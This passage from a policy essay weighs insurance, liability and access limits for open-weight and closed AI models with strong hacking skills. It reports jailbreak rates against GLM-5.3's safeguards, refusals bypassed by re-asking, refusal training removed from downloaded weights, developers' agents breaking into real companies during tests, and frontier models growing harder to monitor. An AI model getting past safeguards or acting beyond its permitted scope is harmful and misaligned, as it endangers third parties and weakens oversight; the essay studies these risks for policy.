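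Nuclear insurers had almost no loss data in 1957 either. They started with a low coverage limit and raised it over the following decades. They also set aside part of the premiums to refund years later if losses stay low. An AI insurer could do the same, and it could learn from near misses such as the 2026 break-ins by developers' own agents. It could also require obvious precautions, such as keeping hacking tests off the live internet, before it can price the risk exactly.

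These replies are stronger for accidents than for deliberate attacks. The comparison with reactors is also limited, because a reactor changes slowly over decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months, and last year's near misses may reveal little about the new one. An insurer would need continuing access to a developer's internal tests, much like the access that governments now seek. If the required coverage is large, insurers might all decline to offer it, at least at first.

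Small developers might then be unable to release anything. Trout's narrow mandate would spare most of them by covering only a few major companies, and Friedman would have smaller, less risky companies pay less. But small companies are the most likely to go bankrupt before they can pay their victims, so it would make more sense to exempt companies whose models can't do much damage.

A high premium may be appropriate for a small developer with a truly dangerous model, because it reflects a cost that other people would otherwise bear. The premium is harder to defend if insurers charge it only because they know too little about small developers to tell the safe ones from the dangerous ones. Cheap, independent testing would help insurers distinguish them, and a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could provide it.

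## What happens to each approach once a model can be downloaded?

An insurer that learns of a dangerous flaw in a model run only on the developer's servers can tell the developer to fix it or lose its cover. The same threat achieves much less once the developer has published the model's weights, because people who downloaded the flawed version can keep using it even if the developer fixes its own copy.

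### What a developer gives up

When a criminal misuses a served model, the developer can check its records, block requests, close the account or withdraw the model.

If the developer has published the weights, the criminal can run the model on other computers, and these options disappear:

- The developer has no record of the requests, because they never reach its servers.
- It can close the criminal's account on its own service, but this has no effect on a copy running somewhere else.
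- It can delete the weights from its website, but anyone who has them can post them again.
- It can't make the criminal keep the safeguards. A classifier is a separate program, so the criminal can leave it out. A tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can often train it away.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that these losses are permanent. Attackers may not need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked again a few times.

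Baptista and Chen report that the Chinese company Z.ai protected its model GLM-5.3 by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights that people download. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report simulated tests in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model.

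A developer can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts doubled the failure rate, but the new model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. A user could presumably train some of the missing knowledge back in.

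Many people want open-weight models for the same features that make them hard to control. A hospital can run one on patient records without sending the records to anyone, adapt the model to its own work, and know that no company will change or retire it.

### Where access limits and monitoring can still work

A hard access limit works through whoever controls the model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ended public access to Fable 5 with one letter to Anthropic. Once weights are published, copies may sit on thousands of computers in dozens of countries, and nobody has a list of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), members of Congress have repeatedly proposed licensing schemes that would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models. Such a law could deter American companies and universities, but it would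 do little to stop a ransomware gang that already breaks more serious laws.

Monitoring could move to the cloud companies that rent out computers. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which fill about 3 terabytes of memory at one byte each. That is roughly a hundred times what a good laptop has, so most people who want to run the model must rent hardware or use someone else's service. Cloud companies know who pays them, and the vetoed California bill SB 1047 would have made them check the identity of customers who rented large clusters.

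But a cloud company does not normally inspect what its customers do, and many of them would leave if it did. An attack may also be too small to notice. AISI estimated that one long attempt to take over a simulated network cost $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with the closed models it compared them to. A criminal could hide a charge that small in a stolen account, or use a provider in a country with lax oversight. Renting hardware also becomes less necessary over time. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models' performance within a year or less.

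The remaining option is to defend the places where the harm would happen. AI Frontiers' commentary lists banks that can block transactions, social media companies that can remove content, security companies that can fix vulnerabilities, and suppliers that can control the ingredients of weapons. None of them needs to know which model an attacker used. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents without knowing whose they were. It used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. However, this approach demands the most from organisations with the fewest security staff.

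Reporting laws are less effective once a model can be downloaded. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a model, and they can do this for an open model too. But they can't report accidents or crimes they never hear about. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of its tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). If that happened inside a business that had downloaded the model, its developer, Z.ai, might never find out. The EU can ask a developer to recall a dangerous model, but a recall would not reach copies that users had already downloaded.

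### How far behind are open-weight models?

All of this matters less if open-weight models are much weaker than closed ones. To measure the gap, researchers usually test an open model, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases. Their estimates differ mainly because they use different tests.

Epoch AI uses one index that combines many tests of general ability and another for hacking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on GLM-5.2.

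To measure hacking ability, AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for someone with more than ten years' experience in security. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger defences.

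| Source | What it tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
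| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skill of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

(The figures for CAISI and for AISI's December test come from the release dates of the models they compared.)

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open models are weaker than their public scores imply, since developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. For hacking, the estimates agree fairly well on a lag of four to seven months. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025.

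Open models may fall further behind the frontier than their past lag suggests. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring.

### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking challenges, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

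CAISI's full report on GLM-5.2 judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. By July, SecureWorld's *Alert* had prematurely claimed that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs and that this changed the whole case for restricting Mythos.

Kimi K3 got further later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in V8, part of the Chrome browser. It turned none of them into an attack that ran code of its choice, while the leading models did so for 20 on average.

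GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August, came closer. Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could, and *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes it as approaching the older model. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, a record for an open model but behind the leading models.

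Kimi K3.1 Pro probably closed the gap. AISI found that it performed about as well as Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on the three new ranges. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these ranges have defences that The Last Ones lacked, including real-time antivirus software and patched machines. On one range, Kimi succeeded in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither model finished the hardest range. Kimi didn't refuse any requests, so the testers didn't need a jailbreak.

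Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, almost exactly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the answer appears to be yes for breaking into simulated company networks. Tests on these networks are weaker evidence about finding unknown flaws in well-protected software, the other reason people worried about Mythos Preview. Closed models have also improved since June.

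### What the delay is worth

When a developer holds back a dangerous model, most attackers have to wait until someone publishes a model with similar capabilities. On this evidence, restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders about seven months.

The benefit of a delay depends on how defenders use it. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, which then had to be repaired. Suppose defenders know of 10,000 flaws and can repair 300 a week. They would fix about 9,000 in seven months but only about 5,100 in four. At 50 a week, they would still have about 8,500 left after seven months.

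Security fixes can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who compares the old and new code can work out the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Each attack needed only one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 to develop. Defenders therefore need to distribute updates faster as well as find more flaws.

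Once an open model matches a closed one, restricting the closed model no longer keeps its capabilities from attackers. Restricting the next, stronger model may delay attackers by another few months.

### Should publication need permission?

An AI Frontiers commentary argues that governments should allow powerful open models by default and, after weighing proven risks against benefits, restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It warns that otherwise everyone will depend on a few companies for an essential technology they can't inspect or adapt. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 140,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen.

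Z.ai makes a similar case for hacking tools, arguing that open-source programmers and small security teams should have advanced defences, not just a few companies with closed models. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, adds that a system used to stop one attack can help stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do. After GLM-5.3 appeared, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with leading hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI would benefit commercially from limits on open competitors, and Z.ai benefits from the lack of such limits.

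The best reason for stricter rules is that publication is irreversible. A developer that waits three months and finds no danger loses three months of benefits but can still publish, whereas one that discovers a danger after publishing can't take the model back. Waiting is therefore worthwhile even when the danger is fairly unlikely, provided that it is serious enough and the developer uses the time for tests that might change its mind.

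AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary replies that restrictions need confident evidence. It found little sign that open models were materially increasing catastrophic risk, and judged that even the best models gave bad actors a negligible advantage. The results for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro make that view much harder to defend for hacking. The objection is still fair where tests show only that a model knows dangerous facts, not that it would help someone use them.

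Delaying a model's release achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available. Moonshot reports that, in its exploit test, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks, slightly more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding Kimi might therefore have protected few people. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest open release, a series of small steps could lead to a model that nobody would have approved as a single step.

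The two sides agree on more than it seems. AI Frontiers' commentary says it would be acceptable, if necessary, to require frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and explain their decision. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The remaining dispute is over who should have to prove their case when the tests are inconclusive.

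According to Axios, the White House's August framework for testing new models covers only closed models and expressly places no restriction on open models after release. So a company that takes part may have to wait up to 30 days to launch a model it could later withdraw, while one that plans to publish its weights faces no equivalent review. Governments can still test open models without the framework. The British and American institutes published their Kimi K3 results four days before the weights were due, but neither could have stopped Moonshot from releasing the weights.

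### Can courts hold a publisher responsible?

In another version of the chemical warehouse fire, the criminal downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals before attacking the cooling system. The workshop owner sues the developer for negligence.

The court would have to look at what the developer did before publication. The developer's own files could show that it never tested the model on industrial systems, or that it saw alarming results and published anyway. The developer would reply that the criminal altered the model, but it could hardly call this unforeseeable, since everyone in the industry knows that people remove safeguards. Its better defence is that the criminal would have used another model, which becomes more convincing as more open models become equally capable.

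The owner might never get that far. OpenAI could trace the Hugging Face breach through its own records, but the publisher of an open model has no such records. Unless the police find the attacker's computer, nobody may know which model was involved. Suppose this cuts the chance of a successful claim to 5%. The developer in the earlier example would then save only $5 million in expected damages by spending $50 million on safeguards, even if it could pay any damages in full.

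A foreign developer is even harder to hold liable. An American victim would have to persuade a court that it has authority over a Chinese company, then collect from a company that may keep most of its money in China. The threat of liability is stronger if the company has customers or property in the United States. Legislators could also make American businesses share liability if they host the model or sell products built on it, much as American law already makes sellers pay for defective products. This would encourage those businesses to choose well-tested models, but it wouldn't affect a criminal with a private copy.

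The American government can pressure foreign developers in other ways. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro three months later.

Liability could either make developers that courts can reach more careful or stop them from releasing models openly, depending on the liability standard. In a hypothetical case, a model would bring $500 million of benefits, but the developer would receive only $20 million of that because most people would use the weights for free. Releasing the weights would cause $100 million of expected harm, and spending $10 million on testing and repairs would halve that harm.

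| Rule | What the developer does | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Publishes without testing | $400 million |
| Negligence, with testing required | Tests, then publishes | $440 million |
| Strict liability, always enforced | Does not publish | Nothing |

Under strict liability, the developer would pay $60 million for testing and expected damages to earn $20 million. A developer that serves its model could charge users enough to cover these costs, but one that gives its weights away can't. A negligence rule works better here because the developer can test the model and then publish it without paying for the accidents that still happen.

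Suppose instead that the model is more dangerous and would still cause $1 billion of expected harm after testing. A developer that had met the standard of care would publish it anyway, at a net cost to society of $510 million, unless a court found that publishing the model was itself careless. Strict liability would prevent publication only if victims could identify the model and the developer could pay.

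A negligence rule also needs a standard that developers can understand in advance. According to a commentary in AI Frontiers, legislators, agencies and courts disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and the industry's emerging customs come mainly from closed developers. If a court decided that reasonable care includes being able to monitor users, no open release could meet the standard. A more workable standard would cover only what a publisher can control, such as testing, the choice of training data, and the decision to delay or withhold the weights.

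Even a clear American standard might have more effect on who publishes models than on which models attackers can download. In 2025 OpenAI kept its open model, GPT-OSS, less capable than its best closed models, and Meta delayed its largest open model and cited safety concerns about future releases. The open models that came closest to the closed ones in the 2026 hacking tests, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, came from Chinese companies that an American court would struggle to reach.

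## What do hard access limits cost, and which dangers justify them?

The US government can stop an American company from serving a model, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing one, and American courts can't easily make that Chinese company pay damages. Stopping the American company burdens it and its customers, most of whom never meant any harm.

### What defenders and attackers did with PHP

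The programming language PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on almost any server using the language. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz independently found both flaws a few weeks later, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and its own tool.

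In June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. If that limit had lasted all summer, Calif and Wiz might still have got access, since Calif had funding from OpenAI and Wiz belongs to Google. Less well-connected researchers would have had a harder time. In *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*, published in July, Kues (2026) described finding a serious flaw in WordPress, the popular website software, with GPT-5.6 and $25. Brokers who trade in such flaws pay half a million dollars for one, according to the title.

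People were so frightened in October because a criminal could have spent the same $25. A small team of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years (Ferreira, 2026, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*). It had stumped human developers, but researchers with AI turned it into working attacks in two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The details then leaked before the planned announcement (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation*). The EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline.

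Some attackers did get through. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked attacker who took full control of 25 servers in four countries on 25 October, four days after the fixes came out. Three of the servers were in a network affiliated with the US government. The attacker's computers had Anthropic's Claude Code installed, along with a hacking tool set up to use DeepSeek and Kimi models. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports a break-in at a European government body that also showed signs of AI agents. Nobody knows how much the AI contributed in either case. By December, Irei's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) was asking whether the security industry had overreacted.

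OpenAI presents the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Its *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers, Wiz, the internet company Cloudflare and others to prepare protections before the announcement. OpenAI benefits from this claim because it sells access to these models, but the dates support it, because defenders knew of the flaw in August and the first reports of attacks came in October. Calif was more cautious, saying that its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

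A longer limit on GPT-5.6 would have risked some of that head start. It might have done little to stop the 25 October attacker, who also had Chinese models to work with.

### Who gets to decide

The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that access limits could hand control of AI to a few companies and government agencies. One of its examples is from the launch of Fable 5, when Anthropic passed requests that looked like distillation attempts to a weaker model without telling users. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and began showing users when this happened. This was a safeguard rather than an access limit, but people who depend on a closed model can't easily tell what they are getting, and they have few alternatives if only a few companies are allowed to offer one.

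Limits can also tie those companies more closely to the government. RUSI points out that without shared rules for access, each developer has to negotiate alone with Washington, and one that has recently fallen out with officials has little power to refuse their terms. Officials can also offer trusted partner status, which may be worth more to a company than staying independent. Other countries have looked for alternatives to American companies. Singapore's national AI programme, for instance, builds on Alibaba's open Qwen models.

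The Stimson Center adds that officials could use export controls either to protect the public or to punish a company they had quarrelled with, such as Anthropic. Even if nobody had a bad motive in June, a developer that officials reject under secret criteria can't tell whether its model failed a safety test or its chief executive annoyed an official.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, offer a useful way to judge such measures in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They consider an intervention more extraordinary, and so in need of a better justification, the more it does any of these:

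- acts on harms that people expect rather than harms that have happened
- restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm
- bypasses the normal process of making law

The letter of 12 June did all three. Anthropic knew of no jailbreak that had led to harm, the burden fell on the company and its customers rather than on any attacker, and no other agency formally reviewed the decision. A licensing law passed by Congress would still do the first two but not the third. Published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a right of appeal would address much of the concern about political favour. They would do less to prevent market concentration, because a large company can afford a licensing department and a start-up may not be able to.

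Supporters of limits can also turn the argument around, since without a law developers decide who gets access, and nobody elected them.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI limits with the American government's attempts to control encryption. Officials feared that criminals would use encryption to hide from the police, so they restricted its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Courts and later officials undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. This is a good warning, but encryption mostly protects people, whereas a model that finds software flaws is about as useful to attackers as to defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan also give a contrary example, in which Americans accepted wider government surveillance as a response to dynamite after a wave of terrorist bombings.

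### Buying time or keeping a secret for ever

The best argument against long-lasting limits is probably Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses "nonproliferation" to mean keeping a dangerous capability from spreading.

Training the best model costs more every year, while matching an existing model gets cheaper. A government can therefore follow the frontier by watching a few enormous data centres, but to stop a particular capability from spreading, such as the ability to hack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would at first only have to guard a few large stockpiles, but eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

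She proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Governments can lengthen this buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting the danger earlier. For software, preparing might mean training the people who run power and water systems, putting the newest AI into widely used defensive tools, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

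On this view, a limit is worth having if someone uses the time it provides. Toner favours some delay before open models match the frontier. The Stimson Center thinks a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limits might help in the short run. They all object to treating limits as the main defence, not to the first few months of Project Glasswing.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) raises several objections to hard access limits. A limit is a single point of failure, so the protection disappears all at once if someone steals the weights or finds a cheaper way to train a similar model. If everyone relies on the same few approved models, one flaw can affect them all, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A model also often lacks the context to determine how its output will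 be used. A persuasive email could be meant to sell shoes or to steal a password, and spam filters and browser warnings can stop the theft whether or not a model wrote the email.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the alternative to access limits resilience, the capacity to take a shock, limit the damage and recover. People can support it without thinking that AI is harmless, or even ordinary. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is merely a new tool, but argues that their policies may be right anyway, because defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* predicts that protecting people from AI will look more like fraud prevention than nuclear arms control.

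Critics also say that limits use up money and attention that should go to resilience. The Stimson Center notes that while the administration was restricting models, it proposed cutting $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. The proposed cut reflects poorly on the government's priorities, but sending Anthropic a letter cost almost nothing, and there is no sign that the restrictions led to the cut.

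Kapoor and Narayanan offer a more convincing version of this argument. They think governments choose limits because limits are easier. The president can restrict a company with one order, while protecting thousands of hospitals, schools and water systems takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies that don't work well together. This difficulty explains why resilience gets neglected, but it is also a reason not to count on resilience. The PHP bug went unfixed for two years after its maintainers learned of it, even though they didn't need an AI company's permission to fix it.

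### The case for licences and bans

Toner agrees with most of the argument for hard limits. Advanced AI may make it much easier to release a new disease or shut down a power grid. Some people would try. Society can't reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions. She rejects only the conclusion that strict control over who gets the models is the only answer. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang draw that conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want governments to track advanced chips, developers to guard model weights against theft, and safeguards to stop models from helping attackers.

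The other tools are weakest against these dangers. The threat of prison does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack, the developer may be unable to pay damages, and staff may dismiss a warning, as they did before the Hugging Face breach. Resilience helps people survive and recover, but a vaccine that takes six months to arrive cannot help those who die before then.

Liability, incident reporting and resilience also rely on people learning from small failures before a large one, as happened in aviation. If the first serious accident could be a pandemic, or an AI system that nobody can switch off, a government has to act before it has the evidence it would normally want. A government that stops a safe model by mistake can reverse that decision later.

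Narayanan and Kapoor reply that estimates of catastrophic risk have no solid basis, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They are right about the estimates, but their point about freedom is less decisive. Letting a developer go ahead also imposes a controversial belief on other people, who could reasonably reject the idea that the risk is small enough for them to bear.

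Licensing was a fairly mainstream proposal in 2023. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested that governments might later license the development and release of the most dangerous models. They thought licensing would be too burdensome for the models of the time. Some of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so people who suspected large companies of wanting rules that would keep out smaller ones could easily point to it.

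The strongest current proposal in the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. It would outlaw AI far more capable than people, along with systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects to how much the bill would cover in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). The article also reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

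### Release, internal use and development

Most of the limits that governments and developers imposed in 2026 were limits on release, which kept outsiders from using a finished model. A limit on internal deployment would restrict what the developer itself may do with the model, such as letting it work unsupervised on the company's network. A limit on development would stop the developer from training the model.

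| Danger | Limit on release | Limit on internal use | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software attacks by outsiders | Delays attackers until they can get a similar model | Has little effect | Delays attackers, but defenders lose the model too |
| Help with biological weapons | Delays attackers, unless someone steals the weights | Makes misuse by the developer's own staff harder | Delays attackers and leaves no weights to steal |
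| Loss of control over the developer's own system | Has little effect before release | Can prevent it, if the rule covers the risky use | Can prevent it, for as long as nobody else builds the system |

The June export controls applied within Anthropic because they covered its foreign employees. But the restrictions depended on a person's nationality rather than their work, so an American engineer could presumably have continued doing the same work.

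A limit on release may even make internal dangers slightly worse. A developer that can't sell its best model can still use it to speed up its own research, while fewer outsiders can study the model and find its faults. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that safety research suffers when only a few companies' staff have deep access to models.

### Software attacks

Hard access limits do the most harm when they are used to prevent hacking, because nearly every organisation has software to defend and only a small fraction will ever be approved for access. Most attacks also do repairable damage. A company can restore its files from a backup and sue for damages, and its insurer and competitors learn from the attack.

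Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, who can search their own systems first. For years, programmers have had free tools that find flaws better than any unaided person can, and these tools have become a standard part of defence. But defences took time to catch up in the early years of the internet, when fifteen-year-olds took major shopping sites and search engines offline.

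PHP2Shell fits this account fairly well, up to the point where someone has to install the fix. Finding a flaw two months before attackers do helps an organisation much less if it takes three months to update its servers. RUSI makes the related point that attention to frontier models can distract from basics such as secure logins and staff who recognise a fraudulent email.

A short limit on a model with a big new hacking skill seems justified if a wide range of defenders can still use the model and the limit has an end date. Once open models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months, the limit mostly gets in the way of people who follow the rules. The case for a longer limit is stronger if a model could take down a national power grid, because people would die before anyone restored power. Even then, the grid's operators would need the model to look for weaknesses in their own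 systems.

### Help with biological weapons

Few people need step-by-step help making a dangerous virus, so limiting that help does much less harm. A developer can let everyone use a model for ordinary biology, block the most dangerous requests, and give vetted scientists a version without the block. Fable 5 already sends risky biology questions to a weaker model. Such limits inconvenience some honest researchers, but hospitals can treat patients without knowing how to make dangerous viruses.

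Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI changes the danger of biological weapons very much. Information about these weapons was on the internet long before chatbots, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. They would focus defences on those needs, for example by having DNA synthesis companies screen orders. Toner would add broader vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring.

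An invented example shows how much depends on whether they are right. Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to start a pandemic, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance with a frontier model's help. Suppose also that a hard limit keeps 95% of them from using the model, and that DNA screening stops 80% of attempts whether or not the attacker used AI.

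| Defence | Average time between attacks, while only closed models can help | Once an open model can help too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 year | 1 year |
| Hard limit | 17 years | 1 year |
| DNA screening | 5 years | 5 years |
| Both | 84 years | 5 years |

The hard limit is the better defence while it lasts, but it offers no protection afterwards. Seven months of it would prevent about 0.55 attacks on average. If each attack killed a million people, the limit would save an average of about 550,000 lives, which would far outweigh some inconvenience in laboratories.

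If Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the model only doubles an attacker's chances, to 2 in 100,000, then seven months of the limit would prevent about 0.0055 attacks, a hundredth of the earlier estimate. That would still save 5,500 lives on average, so a narrow limit with few downsides would probably be worth having, but a ban on the whole model would be much harder to justify.

Nobody has measured the real figure. Toner cites OpenAI's statement in early 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. She concluded then that the period for preparing had already begun, and models have improved a great deal since.

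Open weights are the main difficulty here too, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns. Requiring permission before a developer publishes weights makes more sense for this danger than for the other two. Such a rule would work much better as an agreement between governments than as an American law. Governments may find this easier to agree on than most things, since a pandemic that began in one country would soon reach the others.

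### Loss of control

A developer loses control of its own system when the system acts against the developer's wishes and the developer can't stop it. This can happen without any criminal or customer being involved. Vetted access does nothing to prevent it before release, because the only user then is the company that built the model, as in the Hugging Face breach.

The critics of hard access limits are much less confident in their case when the danger is superintelligence. Toner says her argument doesn't apply, because people have long experience of criminals using new tools but none of machines more capable than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, and that some measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make one harder to control. But they consider a catastrophe caused by superintelligence speculative,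 by which they mean that the true risk may turn out to be zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue partly that companies don't hand important work to untested systems. A model has to perform well at small tasks first, and one that ignores instructions or cheats will fail and go back for repair. In the incidents of 2026, however, the agents broke into real companies during the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage was small, people noticed it, and the developers tightened their procedures, which is how most technologies become safer. But the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a reason to doubt that a much more capable system would leave its developer time to tighten its procedures.

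Most objections to limits on release apply only weakly to limits on internal use. If a developer needed permission before letting a new model act on the live internet, or train its own successor with little supervision, no hospital would lose a tool it already had. But the developer's research would slow, and officials would gain considerable power over a private company's laboratory. This power would need the safeguards against political favour even more than control over releases does, because outsiders would rarely see how officials used it.

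Enforcement is also more realistic, at least for now. Toner notes that the computing clusters used to train frontier models may contain hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide. So a government that wants to know who is building the most advanced systems has a manageable number of sites to check.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act targets the right stage, because it would apply before anyone had built a superintelligence. Its main weakness is that it wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Supporters could answer that the country with the leading companies is well placed to propose a treaty. A treaty would need a way to verify compliance, and Toner thinks features built into chips might eventually provide one, after much more technical work.

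Toner's own argument about uranium also counts against a permanent ban. If systems above a certain level of ability are too dangerous to build, that level stays fixed while the cost of reaching it falls. Inspectors could start with a few giant data centres, but they would eventually have to check ordinary ones, and perhaps individual researchers. A pause that ended once developers could show that they controlled their systems might avoid this, but there is no agreed standard yet for showing it.

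## How can monitoring, liability and access limits be combined?

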